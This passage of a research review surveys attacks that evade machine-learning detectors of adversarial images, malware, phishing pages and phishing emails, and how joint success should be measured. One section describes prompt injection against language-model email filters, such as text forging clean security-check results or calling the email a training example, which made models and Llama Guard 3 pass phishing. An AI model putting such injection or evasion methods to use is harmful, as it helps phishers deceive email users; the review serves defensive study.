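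On CIFAR-10, this detector separated natural images almost perfectly from those made with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that ignores the detector. Adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account, did much better. With changes limited to 8/255 per pixel and a 5% false-positive rate, the orthogonal attack achieved joint success on 66% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The older method, a weighted sum, achieved 77% to 79%, depending on the weight. The detector still resisted attack better than the four that Bryniarski and colleagues had tested. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, the orthogonal attack succeeded against all four at the same settings.

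Yun and colleagues also measured how strongly the two conditions conflict. For 99.8% of 1,000 images, the direction that helped change the label tended to raise the layer-inconsistency score. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients had a median of −0.76, compared with −0.45 in the two-pixel example; a value of −1 would mean they were exactly opposed. At −0.76, removing the conflicting part of a step leaves about 65% of its length, so the attack can usually move closer to meeting one condition without moving further from the other.

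The system did much better with a classifier trained on manipulated images. The weighted attack then achieved joint success on fewer than 7% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Tramèr's test provides a rough check of whether this is plausible. If the classifier labelled 85% of unaltered images correctly, the system would be robust on 74% to 79% of all images, allowing for those it rejects by mistake. The best classifier on Tramèr's list was robust on 79% of images at half the distance, so under the 85% assumption the result would not require a breakthrough. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried stronger attacks aimed at the detector.

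Another way to make joint attacks harder is to keep part of the detector secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (October 2026) describes a detector that compares ordinary image features with features that depend on a secret string of bits. The paper reports detection rates of 84% to 90% on three image collections under adaptive attacks, but these results depend on the bits staying secret. The attacker knew the design but not the bits, so he had to find changes that would work for many possible secrets, much as Carlini and Wagner did for random versions of a network.

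### Malware that must also look familiar

Some defenses against malware also use two models, but for different purposes. A classifier labels programs as malicious or harmless, and a drift detector picks out programs unlike those in the training data. Defenders add the detector because malicious programs change over time, so a classifier trained on last year's may misjudge new ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) assume that human analysts inspect the 500 most unusual programs in a month's collection (out of 6,212 in the Windows data) and block any malware they find. To succeed, a malicious program must be labelled harmless and stay out of those 500.

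Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. In the Windows data, when the attacker used a substitute classifier to choose the changes, success rose from 78% at the smallest limit on their size to 100% at the largest. But when the malware also had to get past a drift detector called CADE, larger changes could lower the rate at which it evaded both. CADE compresses each program's description and measures how far the result is from the average harmless program and the average malicious one. Very large feature values resembled nothing in the training data, so they made the program look harmless to the classifier but unusual to CADE.

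Another drift detector, Transcendent, did not penalise large changes in the same way. The version closest to CADE measured how far a program was from the boundary between harmless and malicious, so a program deep inside the harmless region could count as typical even if it was far from the average harmless program. The effect of a second model therefore depends on what it measures, as well as on how many attacks it stops alone.

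Yang and colleagues' attacks were only partly adaptive. The attacker knew 10% of the victim's training data and used it to build substitute models. He chose changes to fool either a substitute classifier or a substitute for the compressed description, but never combined the two losses. Choosing changes for the classifier alone is like setting λ to 0 in the two-pixel example, where the image got the wrong label and the detector rejected it. The fall in joint success with larger changes therefore shows only that this attack worked poorly against CADE. An attack on both models at once might not have the same weakness.

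The third condition is that the malware has to keep working. Yang and colleagues allowed feature values only to increase, as Biggio and colleagues did for PDF files. For Windows programs, Yang and colleagues changed only 17 of the 2,381 features. For Android apps, they assumed that the attacker could add any of 16,978 features without breaking the app. They don't report running the altered programs, so their success rates count programs that pass both models, whether or not they still work.

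## Do phishing websites that evade detectors still deceive people?

A phishing website that gets past a detector helps the attacker only if it also deceives visitors. Researchers have tested many phishing pages against detectors but have rarely shown people the pages that got through.

### What a phishing page has to do

*Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection* (Panum, Hageman and colleagues, 2020) sets out three axioms for phishing. An attack must be *scalable*, meaning it takes few resources to carry out, which excludes approaching victims in person. It must also be *impersonating*, because the victim has to believe the sender is genuine, and *inducive*, because the victim has to do something that hands over information. The axioms come from a definition that Lastdrager distilled from 113 earlier ones.

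A phishing page therefore meets the goal condition only if the visitor mistakes it for the site it imitates and then enters the requested information. Panum and colleagues point out that an attack becomes less scalable as the attacker puts more time into it, which limits how much time he can devote to meeting this condition.

Panum and colleagues describe a detector as a checklist of attributes, A_D. The detector rejects a page only if the page has every attribute in A_D. A second set, A_T, contains the attributes that actually make a page phishing. Without a detector, the attacker needs a page with every attribute in A_T. Once there is a detector, the page must also lack at least one attribute in A_D. Panum and colleagues call this circumvention, and it is the same as the acceptance condition.

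The attacker can easily meet both conditions if A_D contains something that A_T does not. Suppose a detector rejects a page only if it looks like a bank's login page, asks for a password and does not appear in search results. Visitors rarely check the search results, so an attacker who gets his page listed evades the detector and still deceives people as well as before. Panum and colleagues call this flaw over-attribution. Real detectors usually compute a score instead of requiring every item on a list, but they can have the same flaw if they give weight to something that phishing doesn't need.

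### Three places to intervene

A detector classifies a web page in stages, and *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) identifies three points at which an attacker could interfere.

| What the attacker changes | Access he needs | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|
| The website itself | Only his own site | A real page must be able to have the resulting features |
| The features, while the detector extracts them | Write access to the detector's first stage | The features must pass the detector's checks for impossible values |
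| The features, just before the model reads them | Write access deeper inside the detector | None, so a web address could have a length of zero |

Pierazzi and colleagues warned that a changed feature list may not match any real object. *SpacePhish* argues that this doesn't matter if the attacker can change the features inside the detector, for example on a device they have already taken over. By that argument, earlier attacks on feature lists were realistic, but they assumed access that is hard to get.

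Altering only the detector's description of a page does not affect the goal condition, because the page itself is unchanged and deceives visitors as well as before. However, an attacker with enough control over a device to do this could probably change the verdict directly or record the passwords typed on it, and would have little use for a phishing page. The researchers also argue that phishers prefer attacks that take few resources, because most phishing attempts fail and a page that evades a detector soon ends up on a blocklist. Changes to the website are therefore the best model of what phishers do.

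The researchers compared the three kinds of attack on 18 detectors, one for each combination of two collections of web pages, three learning algorithms and three sets of features. The sets were 35 features of the web address, 22 features of the page's code, and all 57 together. In the attacks that took the least effort, the attacker changed the address, the links in the code, or both, guessing which features mattered without ever seeing a detector's verdict. The researchers repeated the whole experiment 50 times with different random selections of pages.

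The attacks' success depended heavily on the detector. In one collection, the strongest low-effort attack cut the share of phishing pages caught by logistic regression, a linear model, from 86% to 36%. The detection rates of a random forest and a neural network that used the same 57 features each fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. In the other collection, the attack again worked well against logistic regression, but the neural network's detection rate fell only slightly and the random forest's showed no statistically significant drop.

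*SpacePhish* summarises this as evasion of five out of six detectors, where evasion means a measurable fall in detection. The random forests and neural networks still caught most of the altered pages. Blind changes could even increase detection. One random forest that used only the address caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because the changes made them look more like phishing to the model.

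Changes made just before the model reads the features were usually much more effective than changes at the two earlier points. In the first collection, they defeated every detector that used only the page's code, while the earlier changes did much less damage to the same detectors. But against some random forests, an attacker who knew how the detector computed its features did about as well by changing the real page as by changing the features during extraction.

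*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) added 43 kinds of change and an attacker who alters both the real page and the detector's features. This combined attack could cut the detection rate from 95% to zero. It again requires write access inside the detector, so it is a worst case that few phishers could carry out.

None of these detection rates measures joint success. *SpacePhish* assumes that the altered websites still work as phishing, and argues that visitors would not notice the changes to the links because they are invisible on the page. This is preservation by construction, as in the malware studies. The inference is reasonable for hidden links but less safe for the address, which a careful visitor might read.

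### How earlier attacks treated the page

Many earlier studies produced no page that could be shown to people. Of 14 previous studies that *SpacePhish* lists, only six altered real pages or addresses, and the others changed feature lists. Those six include Sabir and colleagues' 2020 attack on detectors that use only web addresses, and Liang and colleagues' 2016 attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. Liang and colleagues succeeded, but needed more than 24 hours of constant queries, a lot of effort for a page that may last only briefly.

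Detectors that compare pictures can sometimes be evaded without spoiling the deception, even though they examine roughly what the visitor sees. They look for pages that closely resemble a well-known site but come from a different address. Panum and colleagues tested an older method of this kind, which measures similarity by how well two screenshots compress together. When they increased the colour saturation of popular websites by 1%, the pages looked almost unchanged, but the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.96. The method compares the bytes that encode each colour, and these can change completely when the colour shifts slightly.

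Panum and colleagues also rebuilt WhiteNet, a neural network that matches screenshots to known websites, and attacked it with changes too small to notice easily. WhiteNet's developers had reported that it correctly matched 62.5% of altered pages, compared with 81% of unaltered ones. The rebuilt version correctly matched only 24.6% of altered pages, compared with 87.8% of unaltered ones. It was trained on different pages, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Panum and colleagues suspect that the original test used too weak an attack.

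Both experiments rely on the small size of the change instead of testing whether the page deceives people. This is more defensible for a website than for an email, because a visitor is unlikely to distrust a fake bank page over a 1% change in saturation. But a small change shows at most that the altered page is as convincing as the original phishing page, which may itself have been a poor copy.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues attacked detectors that recognise company logos, then asked participants how similar the altered logos were to the originals. Later researchers pointed out that a logo is only one part of a page, so a high similarity rating for the logo does not show that the whole page would deceive anyone.

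### Showing people the pages that got through

In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues report what they describe as the first study of how people respond to real phishing pages that had evaded a deployed machine-learning detector. None of the 17 earlier user studies they reviewed, which went back to 2006, had used such pages.

A security company, referred to as Sigma, supplied hundreds of screenshots from late 2022. Its detector compares each page with those of known brands. It blocks the page if it is very confident that the page imitates one of them, accepts it if its confidence is low, and sends the cases in between to human analysts. All the screenshots came from this middle group, and the analysts had confirmed that they showed phishing. The pages had therefore escaped automatic blocking by this detector, though another part of Sigma's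 defences might still have stopped them.

Most of the pages were poor copies. The researchers chose 18 of them, varying in difficulty from very easy to recognise as fake to hard, and added two genuine pages. They told the 126 participants, most of whom lived in German-speaking countries, that the survey was about how people perceive website content. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand.

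The phishing pages scored about 4 on average, and the first five averaged about 4.5. Even a Netflix page that looked nothing like the original scored about 2.8 among men and 3.3 among women.

These ratings are weaker evidence of deception than they appear. Draganovic and colleagues treat a 4 or 5 as a sign that the participant believed the page was genuine, but someone might agree that a fake Netflix page shows a popular brand and still not trust it with a password. The neutral wording kept participants from suspecting that the study was about phishing, but it also made their answers ambiguous. An average also doesn't show how many people were fooled. An average of 4 could mean that everyone gave a 4, or that three quarters gave a 5 and the rest gave a 1.

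The researchers always showed the most convincing copies first, so that obvious fakes would not put participants on their guard too early. People with IT expertise rated the first four phishing pages much as others did but became more sceptical in the second half. Because the copies got worse as the survey went on, we can't tell whether the experts were better at spotting poor copies or had become more suspicious.

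### Which changes people notice

Draganovic and colleagues had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so their study can't show whether evasion makes a page less convincing. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in two studies, each with 235 participants from the United States.

In both studies, each participant saw screenshots of 15 pages, seven of which were genuine, and rated how legitimate each one was. In the first study, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. In the second, four of the eight were real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The other four were phishing pages altered until they evaded the researchers' own random forest detector, which before the attack caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly rejected 4% of genuine ones.

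Each of the four altered pages was changed in a different way. The table gives the share of judgements in which participants mistook the phishing page for a genuine one.

| Type of phishing page | Taken for genuine |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no added changes | 49% |
| Added background image | 50% |
| Small images added at the bottom | 47% |
| Password visible in the input box | 44% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 37% |
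| Added typing errors | 15% |

Only the pages with typing errors and the real evasive pages were significantly easier to recognise as phishing than ordinary phishing pages. The other three changes evaded the detector without making the pages measurably less deceptive. However, with 235 judgements for each change, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

The background image altered more of the page than any other change, yet people hardly noticed it. Only three of the 89 explanations that the researchers analysed for these pages mentioned the background. But a few misspelt words were enough for people to recognise a page as phishing. The mathematical distance between an original page and its altered version would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the altered version still deceived people.

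But even typing errors could help the attacker. The detector missed 2% of ordinary phishing pages, and participants took 49% of such pages for genuine, so an ordinary page has about a 1% chance of both passing the detector and deceiving a person. Participants took only 15% of pages with typing errors for genuine, but the attacker would still succeed more often with these pages if more than about 6.5% of them passed the detector. This rough calculation assumes that the pages in the study were typical of those that pass. The trade-off is the same as in the phisher's choice between messages A and B.

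When participants judged a page to be phishing, they most often cited its text, which came up in 38% of the explanations. The layout and the action the page requested each came up in 23%, and images in 9%. When participants thought a page was genuine, their explanations were vaguer, and many wrote only that it looked like the brand's login page.

Familiarity with a brand didn't protect people. Participants who visited a brand's site at least sometimes had about 16% lower odds of judging its pages correctly than those who rarely or never did. Draganovic and colleagues similarly found that people who knew a brand gave its fake pages higher ratings. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. One participant argued that a fake bank page was legitimate because they had just checked their own account at that bank.

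Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home. But participants saw only screenshots without web addresses and could not click on anything, so they lacked clues that might have helped them. The researchers regard the results as an upper bound on how well people recognise phishing, though the missing clues make that less certain.

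### What real phishers change

The real evasive pages came from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), the study by Apruzzese and colleagues that found 100 adversarial examples among a commercial detector's uncertain cases. Two researchers examined these pages and inferred how the attackers had tried to evade the detector. Yuan and colleagues reprint their counts:

| Apparent tactic | Pages out of 100 |
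|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped images | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

They also found less common tactics, such as background patterns on eight pages, and some pages combined several tactics. An attacker could make all of these changes in an ordinary image editor. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients.

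These pages are good evidence that simple tactics are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses complicated ones. They came from a single detector that compares images, and a carefully computed change might be too subtle to see. The researchers also could not ask the attackers what they intended, and a blurred logo may be a deliberate attempt at evasion or just a bad copy.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to explain why participants recognised the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing. The evasion tactics may have made the pages less convincing, as Dalmiere and colleagues suspected malformed code did in emails. But the two groups of pages also differed in age and in the brands they covered. The ordinary pages came from a collection published in 2018, while the evasive ones dated from 2022 and covered only eight of the 15 brands. Of the comments the researchers analysed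 on the evasive pages, 22% correctly identified phishing and cited the text, while only 9% mentioned the logo, which attackers had apparently altered on many of the pages. Poor writing may therefore have weakened the deception more than the changes meant to evade the detector did.

Some phishers try to evade detectors without changing the page that victims see. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* reports that phishing pages now use bot-detection services and software that recognises a visitor's browser and device. These tools can tell automated scanners from people, so a site could show the fake login page only to people. The researchers also found that many attackers had registered their sites weeks in advance, because detectors treat very new sites as suspicious. Since victims still see the same page, there is no reason to expect either measure to make it less convincing.

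### Evasion and deception on the same pages

Draganovic et al. and Yuan et al. both tested people on pages that had already evaded a detector. This is much better evidence of joint success than separate rates from different pages, but it leaves out how many attempts it took to get those pages. Suppose an attacker alters 100 phishing pages, 30 of them pass the detector, and half the people who see any one of those 30 think it is genuine. A user study of the 30 would find a deception rate of 50%, but a page chosen at random from the original 100 would have only a 15% chance of passing the detector and deceiving a given visitor.

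*SpacePhish* counts how many altered pages the detector misses but doesn't show those pages to people. Its figures can't be combined with those from the user studies, which cover different changes and different detectors.

The user studies also tested only the first part of the goal condition, whether people take the page for the real site. Participants could not enter a password, so the studies did not measure how many would have done so. People may find a page's appearance convincing but still not enter their details because it asks for too much. One participant in Yuan and colleagues' second study became suspicious when a page asked for a credit card number, and another doubted that the delivery company DHL would require a login to track a parcel. Testing whether people enter their details would have required working phishing pages, and Yuan and colleagues used screenshots so that no participant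 could give away real information.

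## How well do phishing emails pass filters and keep their effect?

Many people reach a phishing page through a link in an email, so the email has to work before the page can. The recipient's mail server first checks the sender. It can look up which servers are allowed to send mail for a domain (a standard called SPF), verify a cryptographic signature (DKIM), and compare the results with the address the recipient will see (DMARC). A content filter then scores the message itself. If the email passes both checks, the reader decides whether to act on it.

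The sender checks can establish which domain an email came from, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. They make it hard to send mail in a bank's own name, but a phisher can register another domain and pass the checks with that.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 phishing emails. Of these, 800 pass the sender checks, 200 of those also pass the content filter, and 20 recipients enter their passwords. The joint success rate is 2%, but a study of the content filter alone would report a 25% evasion rate, and a study of the recipients alone would report that 10% fall for the emails.

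Most experiments on phishing emails test only the content filter, and researchers tend to assume the result of sender checks such as SPF. For example, in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) limited their phishing emails to invented or look-alike domains because they expected SPF to catch forged official ones. Experiments that count clicks start with emails that have already arrived.

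### Padding with harmless words

One of the oldest ways to get past a content filter is to add words to the malicious text without changing it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, another paper from 2005, Lowd and Meek studied spammers who pad their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, as the watch seller did when he added office words to his email. This method is well suited to filters that add up evidence word by word.

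In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on current filters. They used 14,571 malicious emails, mostly phishing with some ordinary spam, and the same number of harmless ones. They padded the malicious emails with text from harmless emails until the added text made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the body, and left the links and headers unchanged. The table gives each filter's F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of rejected emails that are malicious. A perfect filter scores 1.

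| Filter | No padding | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, which scores individual words | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| DistilBERT, a small neural language model | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| BERT, a larger one | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| PhishSigma++ | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The researchers did not pad the harmless emails, so the filters they did not retrain made as many false positives as before. From this we can calculate that, at 80% padding, SpamBayes still rejected only about 1% of the malicious emails and DistilBERT about 61%.

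Padding an email with harmless text hardly affects PhishSigma++, the researchers' own filter, because it relies mainly on how well the parts of an email match. It extracts 40 kinds of item, such as the sender's domain, the domains of the links, brand names and urgent phrases, and measures how closely items of different kinds match. In the researchers' example, an email claims to come from the IT desk of a firm called HarborView Capital, but the sender's domain is unrelated to the firm. Padding would not remove that mismatch or the urgent and financial phrases that the filter also counts.

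Shang and colleagues gave PhishSigma++ one advantage by refitting it on the padded emails, while three of the four detectors they compared it with had not been trained on any. Refitting alone can't explain the result, since they also refitted the naive Bayes filter and its score still fell to 0.50. They did not test adaptive attacks, which they leave to future work. An attacker who knew how PhishSigma++ works would try to make the sender, brand and links match better.

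They kept the links because a phisher who deletes his link gives up the attack. This rule only partly tests the goal condition, since it preserves the payload, at least in schemes that need a link rather than a phone call or a reply, but does not show that anyone would click. At 80% padding, a 100-word message grows to 500 words, 400 of them from unrelated emails. A reader may well become suspicious of a password warning mixed with someone's meeting notes, but may not read far enough to see the notes if they come at the end.

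Padding works because the filter can respond to words that the reader ignores. SpamBayes weighs every word, while a person may act on two sentences and a link. Dalvi and colleagues' formula counts each added word against the spammer, but if nobody reads those words, the penalty is close to zero and he can add as many as he needs to get past the filter.

### Changing the words themselves

Other attacks alter the text that the reader sees. The smallest changes affect single characters, as in Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They ran four automated attacks on 498 phishing emails, of which a logistic regression filter had caught 438 before any changes. The most successful attack got 423 of those 438 past the filter. An attack that imitated typing errors, changing at most one character per word,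 got only 35 past it.

Correcting the spelling before scoring the text undid most of the attack's effect. Kulal and colleagues trained a second version of the filter on text whose spelling they had corrected and whose run-together words they had split. The strongest attack got 431 of 443 emails past this version too, but when the researchers put the altered emails through the same correction, the filter caught 406 of them. The attack therefore failed Pierazzi and colleagues' requirement that changes survive automatic cleaning. It did not look for changes that the correction would miss, so it was not an adaptive attack.

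To preserve the meaning, Kulal and colleagues limited the number of changed characters or required another model to rate the new text as similar to the old. These limits still allowed large changes. Against the first logistic regression filter, the strongest attack altered 30% of the words on average, and the one with the similarity limit altered 58%. In Yuan and colleagues' study of web pages, a few typing errors were enough for most people to recognize a phishing page. Emails with misspellings in a third of their words could easily be less convincing. Kulal and colleagues did not test this on people, and they appear to have attacked text already stripped of common words and punctuation, which nobody would receive as an email.

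In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained a logistic regression filter on a collection of 82,255 emails and DistilBERT on part of the same collection. They then tested both filters on 275 emails that other researchers had made in 2023 by altering characters and replacing words. Both filters classified about 99% of ordinary test emails correctly, but only 64% of the altered ones.

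Most of the errors were harmless emails rejected as phishing, which would give an email provider good reason to worry but did not help a phisher. The logistic regression filter missed 21 of the 163 phishing emails (13%) and rejected 78 of the 112 harmless ones. DistilBERT missed 15 phishing emails (9%) and rejected 85 harmless ones.

The altered emails also came from a different collection than the ordinary test emails, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not score unaltered versions of them. Some of the errors may therefore be due to unfamiliar mail rather than the alterations. On a third test set of 5,000 phishing emails generated by a program, the two filters missed 15% and 11%. The altered emails got through slightly less often than these generated ones. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether either kind would persuade a reader.

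A language model can avoid the misspellings by rewriting the whole message. According to Toth and colleagues, Afane and colleagues found that this kind of rephrasing substantially reduced detection. Afane and colleagues tested filters that companies already use, including Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, as well as classical models such as logistic regression. Because it includes filters in use, the study is stronger evidence about real mail than a test on a laboratory model. But lower detection is evidence only about the acceptance condition, and a fluent rewrite can still lose the detail that made the original convincing.

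*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 papers on phishing written by language models and also tests ten published detectors, five from universities and five from industry, without retraining them. It scores each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on text from language models than on text by people. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written emails, scored 0.78 on those and 0.53 on text from language models. Chen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so authorship may not be the only cause of the difference.

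The effect of rewriting also depended on the method and the filter. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 on emails from one rewriting procedure and 0.01 on emails from another, while SpamAssassin scored higher on the second (0.42) than on the first (0.23). A claim that rewritten phishing emails evade filters is therefore of little use unless it names the rewriting method and the filter.

Chen and colleagues took phishing emails that SecureNet had caught and compared the wording of those that Phishing V3, the best of the industrial detectors, also caught with the wording of those it missed. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed emails, depending on which model wrote them. Requests to log in or submit information were also less common.

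The filter may be responding to the same words as the reader. A phisher writes "before today's cutoff" to make people act without thinking, so an email without it may pass the filter but get no reply. But removing the urgency doesn't necessarily make the email less effective. In research that Chen and colleagues cite, people recognised phishing more easily when it relied on scarcity, such as an offer about to run out, and less easily when it also invoked authority. A calmer email that convincingly appears to come from a manager might do better with both the filter and the reader. Chen and colleagues used a model to score the persuasive techniques in each text, but those scores don't measure how many people would comply.

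### Do people act on generated phishing?

Evidence about how readers respond comes mostly from experiments separate from filter tests. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote emails to Harvard students about a Starbucks offer, following rules meant to make phishing credible and fit the recipient's situation. Chen and colleagues report that the study found a higher tendency to click. Heiding and colleagues also tested several chatbots as phishing detectors, but Chen and colleagues report the click and detection results separately, so they don't show how often an email both evaded detection and got a click.

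Ahmed and Pourmoafi cite a 2025 study by Bethany and colleagues, conducted in a large organisation, in which phishing emails written by language models did about as well as those written by professionals. Chen and colleagues quote an industry report of click rates of up to 54% for phishing that used AI, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. That gap probably overstates what the language model contributed, because 54% is a maximum and the campaigns may have differed in other ways. A 2023 workshop study found that emails written by people were more effective.

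These results make it plausible that a language model can write phishing that people believe. They are weaker evidence that people would believe phishing a language model has rewritten to get past a filter, because the rewrite must avoid any wording the filter catches, even if that wording works best on people.

Chen and colleagues found that user studies often ask only whether people think a message is credible or can tell that a machine wrote it, without measuring clicks. These answers don't establish what people would do. Someone may correctly guess that a chatbot wrote a notice claiming to be from the IT department and still follow its instructions, since real IT departments use chatbots too.

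The most direct evidence of people giving away information comes from voice phishing. In experiments with personalised scripts and live conversation by a language model, about half the participants disclosed sensitive information. A third did so despite a clear warning, though the review's wording leaves unclear whether this means a third of all participants or of those who disclosed. Voice phishing bypasses email filters, so these results cannot show how well an evasive email would do.

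### When a language model is the filter

Language models can now also filter phishing emails. They might seem to narrow the gap between how a filter and a reader judge an email, because they can assess the whole message instead of counting words.

Toth and colleagues had two language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, label 3,300 emails and six rewritten versions of each as phishing, spam or valid. Given only the subject and text, Qwen labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid, while Gemini mislabelled only 33 this way. But Gemini also labelled 398 valid emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. Rewriting the emails made Qwen less accurate overall, while Gemini's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to two percentage points.

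When the models also received the sender, links and attachment names, Qwen's errors fell from 1,190 to 882 and Gemini's from 33 to 13. These drops probably overstate the benefit, because a language model had invented most of those details under rules that gave phishing emails deceptive domains and let valid ones use real company domains. A real phisher can use a hijacked account at a real company. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to keep each email's purpose but did not ask people whether the new versions were convincing.

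An email can also mislead a filter that understands instructions by including text addressed to it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems on 100 phishing emails. Five were general language models asked to judge each email. The sixth, Jev, returns only probabilities in answer to fixed questions, and the seventh was Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content.

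Without any attack, three GLM models caught 77% to 81% of the phishing emails, and Jev, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61% to 64%. All six wrongly rejected at most 1% of harmless emails. Llama Guard 3 caught 52% of the phishing emails and wrongly rejected 10% of harmless ones.

The researchers then added short passages to the emails. The most effective one against Jev imitated the results of earlier security checks that had found nothing wrong. It made Jev miss 29% of the emails it had caught before, compared with 33% for GPT-6 Astra and only 8% to 11% for the GLM models. The effect on the GLM models may be small, because language models in this study changed 4% to 9% of their verdicts when given the same unaltered email again. Jev gave the same answer every time. A sentence claiming that the email was only a training example had no effect on Jev but made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the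 phishing it had caught.

These percentages leave out the emails that each system missed without any attack. Jev missed 38 of the 100, and the forged results got about 18 more through, so an attacker who chose the better version of each email would get about 56 past it. For Llama Guard 3, the total would be about 80.

Li and colleagues measured only the filters' decisions, so their success rates don't measure how often those emails would both pass the filter and deceive a reader. A reader who sees the sentence about a training example learns that the email is fake, so the attack makes sense only if the filter takes in text that the reader doesn't notice. A forged field in the data sent to Jev would be invisible to the reader, but the attacker could add one only if the service let his email alter the structure of that data.

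The instructions that a company gives a language model matter as well. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, studied email agents, programs that use a language model to handle mail and that decide for themselves whether to follow a link. He tested 11 models with ten sets of standing instructions on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 harmless emails, all synthetic. Three of the sets gave these averages:

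| Instructions emphasise | Phishing accepted | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 7% | 57% |
| A balance | 30% | 30% |
| Efficiency | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini accepted under 1% of the phishing emails when given the security instructions and 97% when given the efficiency instructions. A detection rate for this model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which instructions it was given. Litvak chose fast, cheap models and left out the most capable ones, so the figures may not apply to the best current systems.

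He then told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the harmless ones. But it caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails in which the attacker had used the same domain for both. Of the longer explanations Litvak collected for accepted emails, 98% were consistent with the models having trusted the match. The email in the HarborView example would also pass this check, because its sender and its real link share a domain.

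Using the same domain for the sender's address and the link doesn't change the visible message, so there is little reason to expect readers to find it less convincing. It may even remove a clue for readers who compare the two domains. The check for mismatched domains was also less precise than it seemed, because the domains matched in 98.4% of the harmless test emails, while ordinary mail often links to another company's calendar or shared documents. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 harmless emails with links of that kind.

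An email agent also changes whom the attacker has to deceive. If the agent follows links without asking anyone, then once it lets an email through, it also takes the action the attacker wanted, and the wording no longer has to convince a person. The attacker may still need to convince a person later, because an agent that opens a copied login page gives nothing away until somebody, or the agent itself, enters a password.

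## What should count as a successful attack when results are reported?

Malware and network traffic researchers are more likely than phishing researchers to check that an input both achieves the attacker's goal and passes as harmless. But they use "attack success rate" for several different quantities, so an attack with a reported rate of 70% can be more dangerous than one with a reported rate of 90%.

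The joint success rate matches what the attacker wants. Suppose he starts with N malicious inputs and alters each input zᵢ to get zᵢ′. Then

J = (number of inputs for which G(zᵢ′) = 1 and D(zᵢ′) = accept) / N.

An attempt that produces no usable input at all counts as a failure.

### All malware, or only what the detector caught?

Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, attacked a detector that classifies Windows programs by their imports, the operating-system functions they declare they will use. It caught 87.5% of malware before the attack. After the attack had added 20 imports to each program, it caught 30%. For 1,000 malicious programs, that means:

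| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 875 | 300 |
| Missed | 125 | 700 |

Dautartas and colleagues divide by all malware, which gives a success rate of 70%. That total includes 125 programs that the detector would have missed without any attack. If it still misses those 125 after the attack, then the attack got 575 of the 875 originally detected programs past the detector, or 66%.

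The two figures are close because the detector was fairly good. If a detector catches only 200 of 1,000 malicious programs, an attack that changes nothing has a success rate of 80% measured over all the malware, but 0% measured over only the detected malware.

Calculating the success rate only over malware that the detector caught before the attack can also mislead. *PhantomCall* (2026), an attack on detectors of Windows malware, reports success this way. One target was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. With its threshold set to reject 1% of harmless programs, MalConv caught 3,662 malicious programs. With the threshold set to reject 0.1%, it caught 559, and the attack got all of them through. The reported success rate was therefore 100%, but about 3,100 of the 3,662 programs needed no attack to pass at that threshold. Readers can see this only if the report gives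 the number of programs detected before the attack.

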